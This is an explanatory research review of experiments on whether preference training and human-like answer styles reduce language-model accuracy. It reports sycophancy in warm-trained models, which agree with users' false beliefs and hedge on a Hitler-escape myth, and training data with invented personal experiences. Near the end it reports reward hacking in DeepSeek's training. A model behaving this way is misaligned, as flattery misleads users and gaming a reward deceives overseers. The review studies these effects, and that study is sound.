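| MATH | Competition maths | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition maths | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Harder competition maths | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
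| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

DPO lowered six of the 17 published scores. MATH, IFEval and IFBench fell by about two points each, and the other three fell by less than half a point. The average across the 15 tests other than chat and safety rose by 1.9 points. DPO also lowered the largest Tülu 3 model's MATH score while raising its average.

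The final stage of Olmo 3's training mainly rewarded answers that a program could check, though a language model judged some. It more than reversed the three main losses from DPO, but four other scores fell, including AIME 2024 by 3.0 points and GPQA by 2.4. The largest drops from training for correctness were about as large as those from preference training, so losses of this size look like a normal result of adding another stage of training.

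For each prompt in Olmo 3's preference stage, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and the rejected answer from a version with 0.6 billion parameters. They assumed that the larger model would generally reason better. No person chose between the answers, so the dip in the MATH score can't come directly from a rater's taste.

This stage also helps separate the effects of imitation from those of preference training. The researchers' model got worse with more SFT on Qwen 3 32B's answers, but improved when they paired those same answers with much weaker ones and trained with DPO. A model that is already almost as good as the one it imitates may gain little from more imitation, but it can still learn from the difference between good and bad answers.

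These published scores probably give a favourable picture of preference training. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of data, used their test scores to help choose the best checkpoints, and found that stopping early was important. A developer who trained for longer, or who looked only at chat ratings, might see larger losses.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), an independent test of Olmo 3, measures how well models distinguish sound descriptions of a study's methods from incoherent ones. The score was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 after two versions of RLVR. The paper describes the improvement as monotonic, but the score fell at the preference stage, DPO. With about 7,680 trials per stage, the 95% confidence intervals for SFT and DPO only just touch, so the dip is probably real. The models could also barely recognise made-up statistics at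 any stage, including after SFT, so preference training did not create that weakness.

### Increasing the strength of preference training

Another way to check whether preference training causes a loss is to vary its strength and see whether the score follows. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* does this without training a new model for each strength. At every token, it combines the raw scores (called logits) from the model before and after preference training:

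$$h=\lambda\,h_{\mathrm{aligned}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the SFT model, and $\lambda=1$ gives the model after DPO. At $\lambda=2$, the change from the SFT model is twice as large as the one DPO made. Changing $\lambda$ approximates training with $\beta$ divided by $\lambda$, so a higher $\lambda$ corresponds to a weaker KL penalty. The experiments used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

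| Strength $\lambda$ | Qwen GSM8K | Qwen MMLU | Qwen TruthfulQA | Llama GSM8K | Llama MMLU | Llama TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 70.4 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 61.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, falls at every step, by 9.5 points at normal strength and 16.7 at double strength. Such a steady decline is unlikely to be noise. Over the same range, its MMLU score falls by only 2.1 points and its TruthfulQA score rises. Llama's GSM8K score first rises by 3.6 points and drops below its starting level only at double strength, while its MMLU score hardly changes.

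Training on the same preference data lowered Qwen's maths score by nearly ten points and raised the other model's by almost four. Qwen's score started much higher and had further to fall, which may partly explain the difference. The prompts also contained no worked examples, and GSM8K requires a written solution, so some of Qwen's drop could come from a change in how it presents its answers, although the figures don't show how much.

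The training method also complicates the comparison, because the researchers froze the original model and trained only one added layer to make the strength adjustable. This seems to have affected their results on MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades two-turn conversations out of ten. Qwen's second-turn score fell from 7.01 after SFT to 6.70 at normal strength and 5.58 at double strength. The researchers call this an alignment tax and attribute it to preference data that contained only single-turn conversations.

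But when the researchers trained the whole Qwen model on the same data, its second-turn score rose to 7.80. Combining that model with the SFT model at double strength gave 8.28. So single-turn preferences alone can't explain the decline, and the added layer probably caused much of it. The GSM8K scores come only from the added-layer version, so Qwen's loss in maths might have the same cause.

The paper's parking puzzle also suggests that the model still had some of the ability it seemed to have lost. After the model answered a question about who owned which car, the researchers asked it to list the car colours from last to first. It ignored the puzzle and listed popular colours instead. When the researchers added "According to the above passage", it gave the right order.

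A weight update that is too large can reduce accuracy even when the reward is for correctness, so a decline when an update is scaled up is weak evidence that training on human preferences in particular does harm. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) scales the change that a training stage made to a model's weights. For Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, accuracy on one measure was 37% with or without the change, but fell to 23% when the change was 1.5 times as large. For the RLVR stage of Tülu 3.1, which rewards correct answers, the normal change raised accuracy from 82% to 89%, but the larger one lowered it to 79%.

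### Why the cause remains uncertain

Some of these losses are hard to dismiss as measurement errors, particularly InstructGPT's drop in SQuAD score when the prompt included examples. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that conforming to human style caused a loss, because the same training changed many other things.

InstructGPT, for example, got worse at translation after RLHF, but comparing the model before and after doesn't show why. The contractors may have preferred a style that made translations worse. But the training data was also more than 96% English, which could have weakened the model's French whatever style the contractors preferred.

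The newer open projects are also limited because none directly tests what happens when a model learns from human choices. Olmo 3 used pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model, Tülu 3 used a language model as the judge, and the experiments with adjustable strength used AI feedback. They are informative about preference training as developers now practise it. Their results are also relevant to training on human choices, since an AI judge may share some human tastes, but they can't replace a direct test.

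The comparison that comes closest to a controlled one is between the versions of InstructGPT trained with pretraining text (PPO-ptx) and without it. Both learned from the same reward model, and the contractors liked their answers about equally well. Yet when the prompt included examples, the version with pretraining text scored 18 points higher on SQuAD and 10 points higher on translation. If pleasing the contractors had made the lower scores unavoidable, both versions should have scored about equally low. This is good evidence that much of the loss was avoidable drift. Style could still have caused some of it, because the contractors might have liked two different styles equally well.

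Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told the contractors who rated its answers to reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball. GPT-3 had answered that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets. To confirm that the instructions contributed to the hedging, the researchers would need to train a second model on the same prompts with different instructions for the raters. They wrote that the exact effect of such instructions needed more study.

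## Experiments that change only the style of answers

Several groups have since trained models on the same prompts with answers in different styles, then tested them on tasks where style should not matter. InstructGPT did not include this kind of experiment. Most of these experiments use no human raters in training, so they are evidence about the style claim rather than about RLHF as a whole.

### Training models to sound warmer

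Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published the best-known of these experiments, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in them to sound warmer. They told GPT-4o to write messages that could come from the user's closest and most supportive friend, keeping every fact unchanged and adding little length (the instructions are reproduced in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

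The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the warmer replies: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. All five were already fully trained assistants, so the experiment compares each assistant with a warmer copy of itself.

Both versions of each model answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which Ibrahim and colleagues reworded as questions about a relative. The models replied in their own words. GPT-4o marked the replies, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

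The warm models made more mistakes on every task. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controls for differences between tasks and models. The original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task, so the warm models made about 60% more mistakes on average.

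Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence to each question to make it more like real conversation. The user might mention feeling sad, express admiration for the model, or state a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Admiration or deference | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
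| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several regressions, so differences of a point or less between rows mean little. The warm models were 11 points worse when users stated a false belief, but about 7 points worse when users stated no belief. Only about 4 of the 11 points therefore come from sycophancy, a greater readiness to agree with the user.

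*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the University of Oxford's press release for the study, gives an example in which a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history, and said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

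### The headline figure of 10 to 30 points

According to the paper's abstract, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 points higher. The press release applies this range to medical advice and conspiracy claims, although the average increases on those tasks were 8.6 and 5.4 points.

The averages in the table exceed 10 points only when the user is sad or mistaken, and none comes near 30. The range therefore seems to describe the worst combinations of model and message. In the paper's chart of results by condition, the scale reaches 25 points for the Qwen model but only 6 for GPT-4o. About 7 points is the better estimate for a plain factual question, and a large commercial model may lose less.

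### Whether warmth caused the mistakes

Length explains very little of the difference. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and longer replies were slightly more accurate. Adjusting for length lowers the average rise in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99. Such adjustments are imperfect, but the change is too small to suggest that length was the main cause.

In the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral instead of warm, and trained "cold" copies of three of the models on them. The cold copies' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer mistakes than the warm copies in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

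The control is weaker for GPT-4o because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold copy, which might have protected it from damage. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they tested cold copies of only the Qwen model and the larger Llama model, and around 90% of the differences were significant. They also trained only one warm copy of each model, so their tests cover variation between answers but not between training runs.

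The design also lacks a copy trained on the unedited replies. Comparing warm with cold shows that style matters, but not how much of the 7.43 points comes from warmth. Training on these conversations might have done some damage that the cold style offset by making answers more direct.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained copies of three models on the original replies and separate copies on replies rewritten with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt. The table shows score changes, in percentage points, on three tests that both studies used.

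| Model | TriviaQA: unedited | TriviaQA: warm | TruthfulQA: unedited | TruthfulQA: warm | MedQA: unedited | MedQA: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2 | −6 | −9 | −9 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −14 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10 | −9 |

Averaged over the nine comparisons, training on unedited replies lowered scores by 6.3 points, and training on warm ones lowered them by 5.9. On these tests, the drop came from training on old chat transcripts, and making the replies warmer did not increase it on average. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between casual conversations and the tasks in the tests.

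The two studies are compatible, though, because differences in their methods could explain the results. Shi and colleagues trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, which gives more opportunity for ordinary forgetting. They also scored TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests and required an exact match on TriviaQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues marked free-text replies. A model might soften a correction when it writes to a user and still pick the right option from a list.

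One of Shi and colleagues' results counts against warmth. They built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, and wrote the answers either in a warm tone throughout or in a tone suited to the subject. Neither version changed TruthfulQA scores by more than 4 points. But on MASK, which measures whether a model stays honest under pressure, the uniformly warm version lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. The version with varied tones lowered two models' scores by 8 and 6 points and raised the third's by 20. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because MASK had only 125 questions and this training set had no unedited version for comparison, but all three models scored lower with the warm version than with the varied one.

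Prompting a model to be warm can also lower its accuracy, without any training. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in the prompt, the effects were smaller and less consistent than with training, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model when users stated false beliefs. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's score on grade-school maths fell from 91.5% to 84.6% as they prompted it to be warmer. With Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's maths score instead rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed prompt led it to work through problems more fully. The same prompt halved that model's score on medical reasoning.

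*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open models with agreeable and disagreeable personas. Agreeable personas made some models much more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others. So the effect of a warm style on one model may not apply to another.

None of these experiments used RLHF. In the *Nature* study, the models learned by SFT to imitate answers that GPT-4o wrote in the style of a supportive friend, and no person compared any answers. RLHF could have the same effect if raters reward warmth, but they would also reward correctness whenever they noticed it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training.

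The rewriting may also have changed more than style. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep every fact, but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. They compared 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. Some of the others may have become more agreeable in content as well as tone. If so, the models learned to be agreeable partly from the content of the replies.

### Shorter and plainer answers in Korean

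Han studied a different style change, from long, heavily formatted answers to short, plain ones. Han does not claim that the shorter style is more human-like, so the study is about response style in general.

Han started with a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. In Korean, 97% of its answers contained bullet points and 85% contained headings. Han used a rule-based program to rewrite a set of answers, then trained the model on 519 of them. Its median answer length fell from at least 1,329 characters (most of the original answers hit a length limit) to 152. Bullet points and headings almost disappeared, and the formal register became much less common.

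Han then looked at a behaviour that the training did not target. KoBBQ is a Korean test of social bias, and half of its questions can't be answered from the text provided. For example, a passage might mention two people without revealing which of them did something wrong. The correct response is that the answer is unknown, but the original model named someone on 18.6% of the 8,139 such questions.

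Han trained models on four versions of the answers, using the same prompts and settings throughout and three random seeds for each version. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the model answered the unanswerable questions.

| Training answers | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in the short, plain style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
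| Unedited (the neutral control) | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Unedited but cut to the same length | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, with doubts and questions kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

Two of the three style runs differ from the original model by less than the margin of error, so an ordinary before-and-after study might have reported no effect. The effect is visible in comparison with the neutral control. Training on unedited answers made the model more cautious, but training on restyled versions of the same answers did not, a difference of 2.34 points (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.60).

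Han could not identify which feature of the style was responsible. Cutting the answers short also removed much of their caution, because answers tend to open with a claim and qualify it later. The share of training answers containing a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%. Short answers that kept their caution should have separated the effect of length from that of caution, but the three runs differed too much to show which was responsible.

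Giving more answers to these questions also meant giving more stereotyped ones. Let $A$ be the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers, and $L$ the share of those answers that match the stereotype. The share of all questions that get a stereotyped answer is $S = A \times L$. Using 0 for the original model and 1 for the trained one, the change splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

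The first part comes from answering more often and the second from a different mix of answers. In the style run with the largest effect, stereotyped answers rose by 1.24 points, of which answering more often accounts for 1.15 and the different mix for 0.09. The model seems to be guessing more, rather than to have become more prejudiced. Han warns that this can't be proved from $L$, because each version of the model answered a different set of questions.

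On questions where the text did contain the answer, the model's accuracy was 88.2% before style training and 89.8% after, so it had not become worse at reading.

The training had a much larger effect on financial warnings. Han asked for guidance about securities and checked whether the answers included required statements, such as that investors may lose their principal. Before training, one detector found such statements in 27.6% of the cases that called for them, compared with 6.1% afterwards. A looser detector found them in 36.4% of cases before and 14.0% after, so both showed a fall of about 22 percentage points.

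Han tested whether brevity could explain the drop by asking both models for answers of a set length. The models did not differ detectably at 100 and 200 characters, and the restyled model was only 3 to 5 points behind at 400 and 800. Making the original model write briefly is therefore enough to reproduce most of the drop. This makes a loss of financial knowledge an unlikely explanation, though it does not prove that the training caused the drop by making answers shorter.

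Short answers can include the warnings. Han next trained the restyled model on answers that included them, and the first detector found the warnings in 94.5% of cases. The model's answers to general questions stayed short, with a median of 204 characters.

These results need some caution. Han's records can't confirm which model produced which financial answers, and nobody checked the detectors against human judgement.

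### Training models to express feelings

The warm models imitated a friendly person but were not trained to speak as if they were one. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) to talk as though they had feelings, intentions and a sense of self. They wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", and used 90 for training.

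This experiment used reinforcement learning, so it is closer to RLHF than SFT is, although it involved no human preferences. For each question, the model wrote several answers, and a copy of the original model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each one suggested inner experience. Training then favoured the answers rated higher than the rest of the group.

Ishikawa and colleagues had noticed that almost any extra training made their models somewhat worse. As a control, they trained a second set of models with the reward reversed, so that answers suggesting inner experience earned the least. When asked whether it felt anxious that its existence would end, a model from the first set wrote that it did, while its counterpart in the second set replied that an AI has no feelings. The researchers trained each version with five random seeds, for a total of 50 runs.

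The table gives the human-like model's score minus the reverse-trained model's, in percentage points. BBQ is the English test on which KoBBQ is based. The last row covers factual questions asked under four conditions, in three of which the user gives an opinion.

| Test | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −1.89 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −1.40 | −0.87 |
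| BBQ, answer not in the text | −1.62 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −3.58 | −0.87 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | +1.52 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| Factual questions, with and without user opinions | +0.78 | +0.21 | +0.45 | +0.28 | +1.57 |

The human-like models scored lower on TruthfulQA in all five cases, by less than 2 points each time. Results on reasoning, planning and long documents showed no consistent pattern. The smallest model also lost about 1.5 points each on instruction following and reading comprehension.

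The BBQ results resemble Han's. The human-like models did worse when the right answer was "unknown" and slightly better when the text contained the answer. We would expect both changes from a model that commits to an answer more often.

The last row of the table probably has the same explanation. The human-like models gave more right answers mainly because more of their replies contained a definite answer that the researchers' software could find. Among replies with such an answer, both sets of models were right between 59% and 66% of the time, and the two versions of each model differed by less than a percentage point. Ishikawa and colleagues instead interpret the result as greater resistance to misleading opinions.

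The reversed control cancels some of the damage from further training, but it doesn't measure how far either version moved from the original model. A gap of one point could mean human-like training lowered the score or machine-like training raised it. For four of the five models, the researchers chose human-like versions that had drifted further from their starting point than the controls had, to avoid favoring the human-like versions. Some of the small losses may come from this extra drift.

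### Training models to chat like people

Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, used DPO to make three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters more conversational. They had a larger Llama model answer each question twice, once in a natural, chatty way and once formally. They then trained the smaller models on 10,884 of these pairs to prefer the chatty answer.

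Readers noticed the change in style. When they compared answers from the new and original models, they chose the new model's answer as more human-like 89.6% of the time for Llama, 89.5% for Qwen and 79.6% for Mistral. Voters judged which answer seemed more human, not which was better, and many of them were high school students.

On a standard set of six benchmarks, the models' average scores fell by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. But scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell by 9.1 points for Llama, 3.0 for Qwen and 9.3 for Mistral. Without IFEval, the average did not change for Llama and rose slightly for the other two.

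This is a plausible effect of chattiness, since a casual reply is less likely to respect a word limit or a required format. But the evidence is weaker than in the other experiments because there was no control model. Preference training on formal answers might have lowered IFEval scores too, as DPO did by two points in Olmo 3. The steady average also includes a test that could not have detected a loss, because Qwen scored zero on difficult maths both before and after training.

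The training answers also contained falsehoods that no benchmark would detect. For a question about advice the model had received, the preferred answer described a saying from the speaker's grandmother, while the rejected answer explained that a language model has no personal experiences. The human-like style can't be separated from the content here, because sounding like a person required claiming experiences that a model can't have.

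### Whether people want human-like text

If raters dislike human-like text, RLHF has little reason to produce it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured the human-like tone of a text $s$ by how much more naturally it follows "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

$$T(s)=\log\frac{P(\text{“He said ”}+s)+P(\text{“She said ”}+s)}{P(\text{“It said ”}+s)}$$

The probabilities come from GPT-2, an early language model. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a related score from the same paper. That score compares speakers such as a friend and a stranger.

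Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to five large collections of compared answers. In all of them, the preferred answers were less human-like on average, although the largest gap was only about 4%. For greetings, however, the preferred answers were about 3% more human-like.

The preference Cheng and colleagues found seems to conflict with the Arena votes, in which very positive answers usually beat neutral ones. Both results can be true because cheerfulness is only part of human-like tone. The cause of the preference is also unclear, because many pairs of answers came from models of different quality. In one example, a weak model's answer gave its age as 30 and lost to an answer explaining that an AI has no physical form, and the voter may have chosen the second answer because it was true.

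To test the preference more directly, they used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was the less human-like one. They then asked people to compare its answers with the original model's on prompts where the tone had clearly changed. People preferred the less human-like answer 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some found the new answers clearer and more informative, while others missed the friendliness.

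The less human-like model also scored higher than the original on RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers. Ordinary preference training is enough to explain the gain, because a control model trained on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone did about equally well. But the control model's tone had also become less human-like, so the comparison can't rule out that the change in tone helped.

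Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the benchmark itself. In one set of maths questions, 94% of the wrong answers contained the word "I", and almost none of the correct ones did. A model that has learned to avoid "I" would score higher on these questions without being better at maths. On RewardBench's section on ordinary chat, the correct answers were more human-like than the wrong ones, and the model's score fell.

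### Which styles cost what, and why benchmarks can miss it

| Experiment | Change of style | What got worse | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warmer | Free-text factual answers, by 7 points on average and 11 to 12 when users were sad or mistaken | Broad knowledge and grade-school maths |
| Han | Shorter and plainer | Leaving unanswerable questions unanswered, by 2 points against the neutral control; risk warnings, by 22 points | Questions with an answer in the text |
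| Ishikawa and colleagues | Expressing feelings | TruthfulQA, by up to 2 points; unanswerable questions, by up to 4 | Most reasoning tests |
| Çalık and Akkus | Chattier | Following precise instructions, by 3 to 9 points | Five other benchmarks, on average |

Most of these losses concern whether a model's answer corrects the user, admits that the model can't tell, adds a warning or keeps to a required format. There is much less evidence that the models lost knowledge or reasoning ability. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

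A model that could give the correct answer but doesn't is still less accurate for its user. The experiments therefore support the limited claim that some styles make some answers worse, and warmth is the best-documented case. They give little support to the broader claim that writing like a person uses up or damages a model's general ability. Han's results also show that a style can have drawbacks without being particularly human-like.

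Standard benchmarks can miss these losses because they leave out the situations in which style matters. An MMLU question does not come from a sad user who believes the wrong answer, so the model has nobody to agree with or comfort. Benchmarks usually score only what the question asked for, so a missing risk warning or an invented grandmother does not lower the score. Averaging also hides losses, as when a 9-point loss on IFEval became a loss of about one point over six tests.

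The answer format probably matters too. The warm model's reply about Hitler treated his escape as an open question without quite asserting that it happened, and a multiple-choice test has no option for that. This might explain why warmth did much more harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' free-text tests than in Shi and colleagues' multiple-choice ones, but the two studies also used different models and amounts of training. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same warm model the same questions in both formats, with a copy trained on unedited replies as the control.

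## Experiments that keep the model's reasoning readable

RLVR normally rewards only the final answer, so a model's chain of thought can take any form that leads to the right result, even one a person can't follow. Requiring it to read like human language therefore adds a constraint. Reasoning text is a better test than chat answers of whether conforming to human style reduces capability, because a friendly or tidy style is part of what users want from chat.

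In principle, such a constraint can never raise the best achievable score. Let $\Pi$ be all the policies available to training, $H$ the ones whose reasoning people can read, and $R$ the average reward. Then

$$\max_{\pi\in H} R(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi} R(\pi)$$

because a search over fewer options can't find a better best option. The two sides are equal if some readable way of reasoning works as well as any other. Real training also stops well short of the maximum. It starts from a model that has learned from human text and runs for a limited time, so keeping it close to human reasoning might even help it find good solutions sooner. Only experiments can show how large the loss is, or whether there is one.

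### DeepSeek's argument against human examples

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to replicate human thinking caps its performance at the level of the examples and keeps it from finding better, less human-like ways to reason. They add that written solutions usually leave out the steps where the writer checked the work or corrected a mistake, so a model that learns from them gets little practice at either.

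To avoid this, they trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no SFT. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for putting the reasoning and the final result between the right markers. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

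$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four of the 16 are correct and all follow the format, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The reward placed no other condition on the reasoning.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's ordinary assistant, V3, built on the same base model, scored 39.2%. The gap shows that ordinary assistant training had left a great deal of ability unused. It is weaker evidence that human examples were the cause, because R1-Zero's training concentrated on problems with checkable answers and V3's did not.

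R1-Zero's reasoning was also closer to human writing than the argument might suggest. In the middle of an algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Nobody had trained it to write like this, but its base model's training data included a large amount of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning selected among ways of reasoning that the model had first learned from human text.

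### The human-style cold start

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at general writing. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added what they call a cold start. They collected R1-Zero's correct and reasonably readable solutions to thousands of problems. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. So R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. The researchers say they did this mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but they acknowledge that it may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

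The researchers then trained R1 in three more stages. They applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, used the resulting model to generate a much larger set of SFT examples, and finished with reinforcement learning that rewarded both correctness and preferred answers. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese national maths olympiad, and AlpacaEval uses a model to judge answers to open-ended requests. Codeforces and LiveCodeBench test competitive programming.

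| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After reasoning RL | After larger SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
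| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold-start model scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. Those gaps don't isolate the effect of human style, because DeepSeek trained the cold-start model from the base model, not from R1-Zero, using a few thousand examples and no reinforcement learning. R1-Zero began its training at 15.6% on AIME, so the cold-start model's 59.0% is a large gain from very little data. The cold-start model also did better than R1-Zero on both programming tests and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

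Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker reasoning scores to the small cold-start dataset, and a later result partly supports this. For the larger round of SFT, they started again from the base model and used about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these contained reasoning, from which the researchers had removed wrong answers, mixed languages and long paragraphs. Trained only to imitate these examples, the model scored 78.1% on AIME, level with R1-Zero. However, the examples came from a different model, so dataset size wasn't the only change.

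Comparing R1-Zero with the final R1 is fairer because both went through reinforcement learning. R1 scored higher on 14 of the 20 tests that DeepSeek reports for both. It trailed R1-Zero most on CNMO, by 9.3 points, and on GPQA, by 4.3. R1-Zero is unlikely to have memorised the CNMO answers, because the base model's training data ended before that competition. The human style might account for these losses. But DeepSeek also used about 101,000 GPU hours to train R1-Zero and only 41,000 to train R1, so the losses may instead come from less training.

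R1 started from human-style reasoning and still equaled or passed R1-Zero on most tests. The project lacks a second R1 that started from the same R1-Zero solutions without the rewriting, so its results can't show whether R1 would have been better without the human-style start.

### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek did run a controlled experiment on one part of readability. During R1's reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded the model for keeping to one language:

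$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

They added this to the reward for a correct answer, which is 1, so switching languages lowers the expected reward unless each percentage point of text in the other language raises the chance of a correct answer by at least a point. Borrowing an English term or two barely reduces the reward, but working through half of a problem in English would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by 50 points to make up for the loss.

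DeepSeek tested a language-consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without it. The model had already learned from R1's examples. Its reasoning stayed consistent with the reward but increasingly mixed languages without it as training went on. Maths scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

DeepSeek's experiment with keeping a model's reasoning in one language is one of the few that change only a readability requirement while the model learns from correctness. It found a small loss, and only in coding. However, DeepSeek used one small model and reports no repeated runs, so the slight difference could be noise. A person may also still be unable to follow reasoning that stays in one language.

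### When the helpfulness reward rose and coding scores fell

In another run, DeepSeek trained a model for longer against its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it is an instance of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured.

The preferences behind that reward model came from DeepSeek-V3, which compared two answers to each prompt. The researchers averaged four judgements per pair, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. The lost coding ability is therefore evidence about training on a model's preferences. Human raters' preferences might have produced the same result, but the experiment didn't test that.

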